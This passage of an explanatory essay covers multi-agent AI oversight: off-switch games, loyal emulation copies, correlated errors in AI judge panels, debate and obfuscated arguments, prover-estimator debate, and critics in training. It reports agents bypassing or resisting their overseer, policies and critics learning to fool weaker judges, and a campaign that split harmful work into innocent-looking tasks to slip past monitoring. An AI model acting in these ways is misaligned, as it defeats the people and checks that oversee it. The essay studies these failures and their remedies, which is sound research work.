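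All these shared-payoff failures require an overseer who makes mistakes. If the overseer always picked the best option, waiting could never do worse than acting, because waiting only gives him more options. A more reliable overseer therefore makes a group safer both by choosing better and by giving the agents less reason to bypass him.

The agents in the model choose simultaneously and can't talk. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication, hierarchy or taking turns might make things better or worse. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) used an earlier model to show that designers can make several agents corrigible in particular cases by giving them suitable beliefs. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites another result, in which private information leads even a single aligned agent to resist shutdown. Copies that only answer questions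 have no actions to take without approval, so these findings matter most for collectives whose members can spend money, run code or launch something themselves.

### Loyal copies, and whom they would serve

Carl Shulman thought copies could go much further than human groups in overcoming such problems. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. Its owners could save a copy, test thousands of duplicates in staged situations to find out what they were loyal to, and then run as many more as they needed. Because experience might gradually change a copy's values, each would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by a fresh one from the same saved file. Shulman used the term *superorganism* for a group whose members would accept this for the sake of its shared aims.

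He gave reasons to think some people would accept. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned toward thinking a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might not expect to survive but would still give up their lives for a cause, as soldiers do. Someone who cared equally about two of her future copies would also want them to care about each other, which would help with the lifeboat problem.

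The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", as the example of the two doctors shows. He also thought keeping values matched would be expensive. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge them again. If the hospital keeps returning to one saved Dr. Lind, it loses what the pharmacy copies learned, but if it doesn't, the copies' values may diverge. Hanson expected contracts and property rights to provide most of the benefits more cheaply. He conceded that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a little better than strangers.

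Even if Shulman is right, regular deletion removes only the drift that happens inside a copy. A fresh Dr. Lind would still read the drifted discharge handbook. To remove that drift too, the hospital would have to restore its records as well as its staff, and it would then lose any warnings earlier copies had written down.

The tests would show what the copies are loyal to, but someone has to decide which loyalties to keep, perhaps the person who was copied, the company that owns the file or a government. Shulman noted that uniform copies could staff a whole army, police force and civil service, and could use this power to protect a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent tyranny. A superorganism made of a tyrant's copies might inherit its members' values perfectly and still be dangerous to everyone else. Human organizations are partly protected by the clerk who leaks a document or the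 engineer who refuses to sign, and a group chosen for loyalty would have fewer such people.

The group's loyalty to its own aims could also make it more dangerous to outsiders. In one of Shulman's examples, two powers could each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find that loss unbearable, but a superorganism might attack anyway because it could regard the deaths as routine deletion and replacement of copies. Shulman also worried that competition between such groups would reward risky changes to the copies' minds until their values were no longer recognizably human. He therefore thought people should select and test the earliest ones very carefully.

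### What each failure needs

Wei Dai's objection rules out much of the evidence from human history. The organizations that came closest to having an emergent goal, such as Wells Fargo, relied on employees who wanted to keep their jobs. Without that motive, it is much less clear why anyone would keep finding new ways around each obstacle. Wentworth's reply holds for failures caused by divided information, which can happen even when members are careful and unselfish, but these are mostly collective errors. Selection is more troubling because it can push many outcomes in the same direction without any conflict among the members.

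| Failure | What it needs | In a tree of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do what earns a bonus instead of what their employer wants | Conflicting interests | Unlikely, unless copies want rewards for themselves |
| Leaders or allies turn an organization to their own ends | Conflicting interests | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Groups compete harder than individuals would | Conflicting interests | Only if somebody gives teams of copies rival goals |
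| Two nations' systems act before their governments can decide | Conflicting interests, and doubt about what the other will do | Only if copies serve different sides |
| Everyone leaves it to someone else to object | Divided information about who will speak | Likely, unless one copy has the job |
| A harmful plan looks innocent in pieces | Divided information | Likely |
| A cascade settles on the wrong answer | Divided information, with choices passed on but not the evidence | Likely if copies see earlier verdicts |
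| Discussion makes a one-sided view stronger | Divided information, with most new arguments on one side | Possible if copies have read different things |
| A panel approves what most or all of its members would refuse | Different judgments on each condition, often from divided information | Likely when only the top copy sees the conclusion |
| Agents with opposite forecasts override their overseer | Divided information and an overseer who makes mistakes | Possible if copies can act without approval |
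| Gripping messages crowd out accurate ones | Selection, and readers who can't check | Likely, and worse in a larger tree |
| Assistants learn to manipulate the person they advise | Selection over repeated rounds of training | Possible even if every copy means well |

The engineers who got used to damaged O-rings don't fit neatly into any row. Customer pressure and incomplete summaries made the problem worse, but a well-meaning engineer working alone with all the data could also come to accept this year's damage because he had accepted last year's. This drift requires only a memory of past decisions and a habit of treating them as the standard, and a tree of copies that keeps records could have both.

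## What this means for oversight by many people or many model copies

If a collective can go wrong without any member intending it, it needs oversight, and for a powerful AI system the overseers will often be a collective too. In one scheme Hubinger reviewed, a person working with copies of a model repeatedly inspects that same model for signs of deception. But overseers can share a blind spot, follow one another or see only fragments, just like the systems they oversee.

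In the simplest form of this oversight, one model grades another's answers. Developers use the grades as a training signal when no program can check the work, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In a panel, several judges vote. In a critique, another model looks for flaws before the judge decides, and the first model may then answer with a critique of the critique. In a debate, two models argue for opposite sides and the judge rewards the winner. Monitors are models that read what other agents are doing and flag anything suspicious.

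Laboratories already use some of these methods. Shen and colleagues at Anthropic used model graders to compare teams with single agents. According to Anderson, a monitor is usually a different model from the agents it watches, but from the same family. The clearest account of debate from a laboratory describes an experiment in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

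### What a hundred judges are worth

Suppose *n* judges each estimate how good a plan is. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, their mistakes are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n*σ² from the judges separately, plus *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

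σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

For *k* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*k*. The two are equal when

*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

So a hundred copies with *r* = 0.25 are worth 100/25.75, or about four independent judges. A million copies would also be worth about four, because *k* cannot exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Most that any number can be worth |
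|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The correlation depends on both who the judges are and what they see. If copies of Dr. Lind have all read the same file, *r* may be close to 1.

The formula covers only scattered errors, since averaging leaves a shared bias, such as a weakness for confident writing, unchanged.

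Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out a similar limit for yes-or-no votes. In their model, each verdict depends partly on a factor that affects all the judges, such as how misleading the case is, and partly on chance. In a very large panel the chance part cancels out, and the majority is wrong whenever the shared factor is bad enough. If one judge is right with probability *p*, the error rate of an endlessly large panel is

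Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where ρ measures the influence of the shared factor and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the panel is wrong 14 percent of the time, while a single judge is wrong 20 percent of the time. (For the same votes, ρ usually comes out higher than *r*, so the two aren't interchangeable.)

A panel can require more than a simple majority when approving a dangerous plan is much worse than rejecting a good one. Li and Hai reduced their measure of total loss by about 16 percent when they set the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is and how correlated the errors are, and most of the reduction came from the first factor. But when errors are strongly correlated, even a unanimous vote gives limited protection, because a case that fools one judge will probably fool the rest.

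### How alike the models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. Accurate models also tended to share mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

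Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with an index that corrects for chance agreement. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would, by chance, both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would match on 82 percent. If they actually match on 91 percent, which is halfway between 82 and 100, the basic form of the index is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

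They found that models acting as judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. A model judging a copy of itself is the extreme case of this problem.

Newer work estimates how many independent judges a panel of such similar models is equivalent to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72 percent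 of the time, only slightly better than the average member's 68 percent and about equal to the best member's score. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases.

Kohli estimated that a group of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on tasks like these. The comparison may favor people, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. Some of the models' shared errors could be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

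Models look even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 models with independent errors.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the models that were right were often outnumbered. A developer can pick the best model only after testing all of them on questions with known answers.

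Li and Hai studied the use of one model as several judges. They had 28 models check facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers that might repeat common misconceptions, and sampled each model's verdict several times. The median correlation between samples from one model was 1.00, compared with about 0.6 between open models from different families. Taking the majority verdict from three samples of one model barely reduced its losses.

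Most of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. If models' mistakes have kept getting more similar as models improve, panels of the newest models may be even worse.

Hugh's copies should agree on how much he cares about costs forty years away, because the tree is supposed to serve goals he endorses. Their similarity does harm when they all misjudge what a plan will do, or all fail to notice that it raises a question of value.

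### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate might get around the limit on what adding more people or model copies can achieve, because even two identical models will look for different things if one wins by defending an answer and the other by attacking it. Suppose a model has written a program too long for anyone to review. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, the first model cites a library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. A person can then settle the argument by checking the version number.

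In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems. They had already repaired several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a debater could change what an ambiguous statement meant, so the rules for AI debaters let an opponent question a saved copy of that debater. The copy wouldn't know which part of the argument was in dispute, so it couldn't choose the most convenient meaning.

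They had no fix for a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim supports his answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, he has a large argument that contains a mistake, but neither he nor his opponent knows where it is.

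Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this claim into two subclaims, that there are no factors below some value and that there are none above it. His opponent knows that at least one subclaim is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, and that would take far too long.

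Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, since the opponent could explain why testing is easy and factoring is hard. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to tell them from honest ones. If a false argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check 20, the judge has a 2 percent chance of finding the mistake. An honest argument with 1,000 correct steps will look nearly the same, because a dishonest opponent can insist that it also has a flaw somewhere.

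The same argument could get through Hugh's tree, where each copy would check one step and almost always find it sound. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a large argument is trustworthy only if a random search would find a single flaw in it, or if its conclusion would survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions had no such argument to support them. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience but unable to set out the reasons in steps a layperson could verify.

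### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake.

1. A *prover* gives an answer and breaks its case into a few subclaims.
2. An *estimator* states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It then breaks that subclaim down in turn.
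4. At the last level, a person judges a small claim directly.

In each round, the prover gains if it correctly names the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it names the wrong one. The estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains nothing, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from everyone.

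Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can always win if it can answer all the subclaims correctly and its argument is *stable*. They also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, using computing effort comparable to the prover's.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ (unrelated to the ρ in Li and Hai's formula). Suppose a drug worked in two-thirds of its studies. A quarter of those positive results would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100.

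The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and repaired by redefining stability. Even in the corrected result, the estimator's effort grows roughly as 8 to the power of the number of subclaims, a factor of 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with every level. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, while a single round can be worth as much as 1, so it would be a very weak training signal.

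If a true claim has no stable argument, the prover will lose even when it is honest. This failure is safe, but it makes the method less useful, and nobody knows how many important claims have stable arguments. The theorem also assumes that people's judgments at the last level are correct. But a judge who sees only a request for average incomes by zip code may reasonably approve it, even if the request is part of a predatory lender's plan.

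### Whether critics help weaker judges

Recent experiments show that a critic can sometimes help a judge evaluate a system stronger than the judge itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

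In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. This explanation is a promising guess, since it rests on only five pairs. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

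*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests with 507 people. The questions covered little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It didn't improve when a single copy argued for one answer, which might be true or false. Even with the improvement from debate, participants did not do much better than chance.

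The results were mixed when weaker models judged the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72 to 48 percent. The larger models had less room to improve than people did, because they already answered most of the questions correctly, but that can't explain why some judges got worse.

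Training is a harder test, because the model has time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model for mathematical solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted. Without a critic, the model's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy up for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded answers that were actually correct. The model learned to fool an even weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of rebuttal made up for that. So critiques of critiques may be more useful in training than they were in Elasky and colleagues' tests of finished answers.

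The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. A 150-word limit prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle points. Kenton and colleagues think an unrestricted critic will probably learn to exploit the judge. Anderson similarly warns that using another model to catch bad behavior in training may teach agents to hide it better if the behavior still earns a high reward.

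All these tasks have known answers, so the experiments measure how well judges catch errors but not whether they would notice that a group's values had drifted.

### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | What it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before discussing | Cascades, conformity and polarization | Fairly good for factual questions | Members can't learn from one another first |
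| Use different models or people | Shared mistakes | Good that variety matters, weak that different brands provide it | Some judges may be less accurate or have other values |
| Let somebody see the whole task | Harm that looks innocent in pieces, and problems everyone leaves to someone else | Good for small teams | Time, and dependence on one reader |
| Check against outcomes | Persuasive but false reports, and judges whom a model has learned to fool | Strong where outcomes are available | Delay, and harm if the check is faulty |
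| Test the whole system | Failures that appear only in groups | Strong that such failures exist, weak that tests will find them | Many sizes and arrangements to test |

The easiest remedy is to have members judge before they discuss. Carro and colleagues also had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then agree on a verdict. The copies were told to hold true or false beliefs about the topic, so their accuracy started at about 50 percent. Having to reach agreement lowered it from 49 to 44 percent, whereas panels that voted without talking reached 54 percent. In panels of seven copies, members in the minority gave up a right answer 17 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 9 percent of the time.

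Discussion sometimes helps, though. In panels of seven that mixed several models, it raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Members in the minority corrected a wrong answer 28 percent of the time and gave up a right one 11 percent of the time. For people, talking after the debate made no difference. A sensible rule would be to record everyone's private verdict, then allow discussion, and keep both results. If everyone starts with the same mistake, neither result can expose it.

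Using more varied models is the natural way to reduce shared mistakes, but buying them from several companies doesn't guarantee variety. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family were only slightly more alike than two from different families, and the models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different families. Measuring the correlations between models' mistakes directly would be better, and may take only about 200 questions with known answers, the point at which Kohli's estimates stabilized.

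Replacing some of Hugh's copies with other people would probably reduce shared mistakes. But those people might want different things, which would bring back the conflicts of interest that the tree was supposed to avoid. It may be safer to let them advise and object without giving them a vote.

When a group behaves worse than its members, the remedy with the best direct evidence is letting somebody see the whole task. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, naming a safety lead closed most of the gap between coding teams and a single agent, while having the coders review one another's work did not do so reliably. Seeing only fragments of a task can mislead overseers outside the laboratory too. Anderson describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks that Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognize.

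This remedy is limited on the tasks amplification is meant for, because they are too large for one person to take in. Nobody can take in all of a city's economic policy, for example. The remedy also conflicts with the need for variety, because judges who all read the same complete file will tend to make the same mistakes. Giving them different parts to read adds variety, but they may then miss how the parts fit together. One compromise is to give most judges different evidence and let one or two see as much of the whole as they can.

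Checking against outcomes avoids relying on the judges' shared opinions. Kenton and colleagues got their best results by rewarding correct answers, and debate closed only 45 percent of the gap between those results and those of a judge working without a critic. But when the check is wrong, it can spread bad behavior, as the faulty programming test did among Vaid's agents. Some outcomes also arrive too late, and no outcome can settle how much future costs should count. A developer can still use questions with known answers to find out which judges to trust on the others. Reliable judges also help because, in the off-switch models, agents have less reason to bypass an overseer who seldom makes mistakes.

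Shen and colleagues concluded that combining aligned agents does not by default produce an aligned team, and that teams need their own safety evaluations. Developers have done little such testing. In August 2026, Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in the documents that laboratories publish with new models. One was a set of basic ability tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was a simulated business competition.

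He is particularly worried about failures that affect many copies at once. If something in a shared codebase leads one agent to misbehave, every copy that reads it may do the same, even though none had a bad goal beforehand. Testing one agent in a clean environment would miss this, and so would testing a whole team on a codebase without the trigger.

Size is also a problem because a large group may behave differently from a small one, as in Flint and colleagues' word-matching game. A test for an emergent goal would have to block the routes a group is using to reach it, as well as record how the group behaves.
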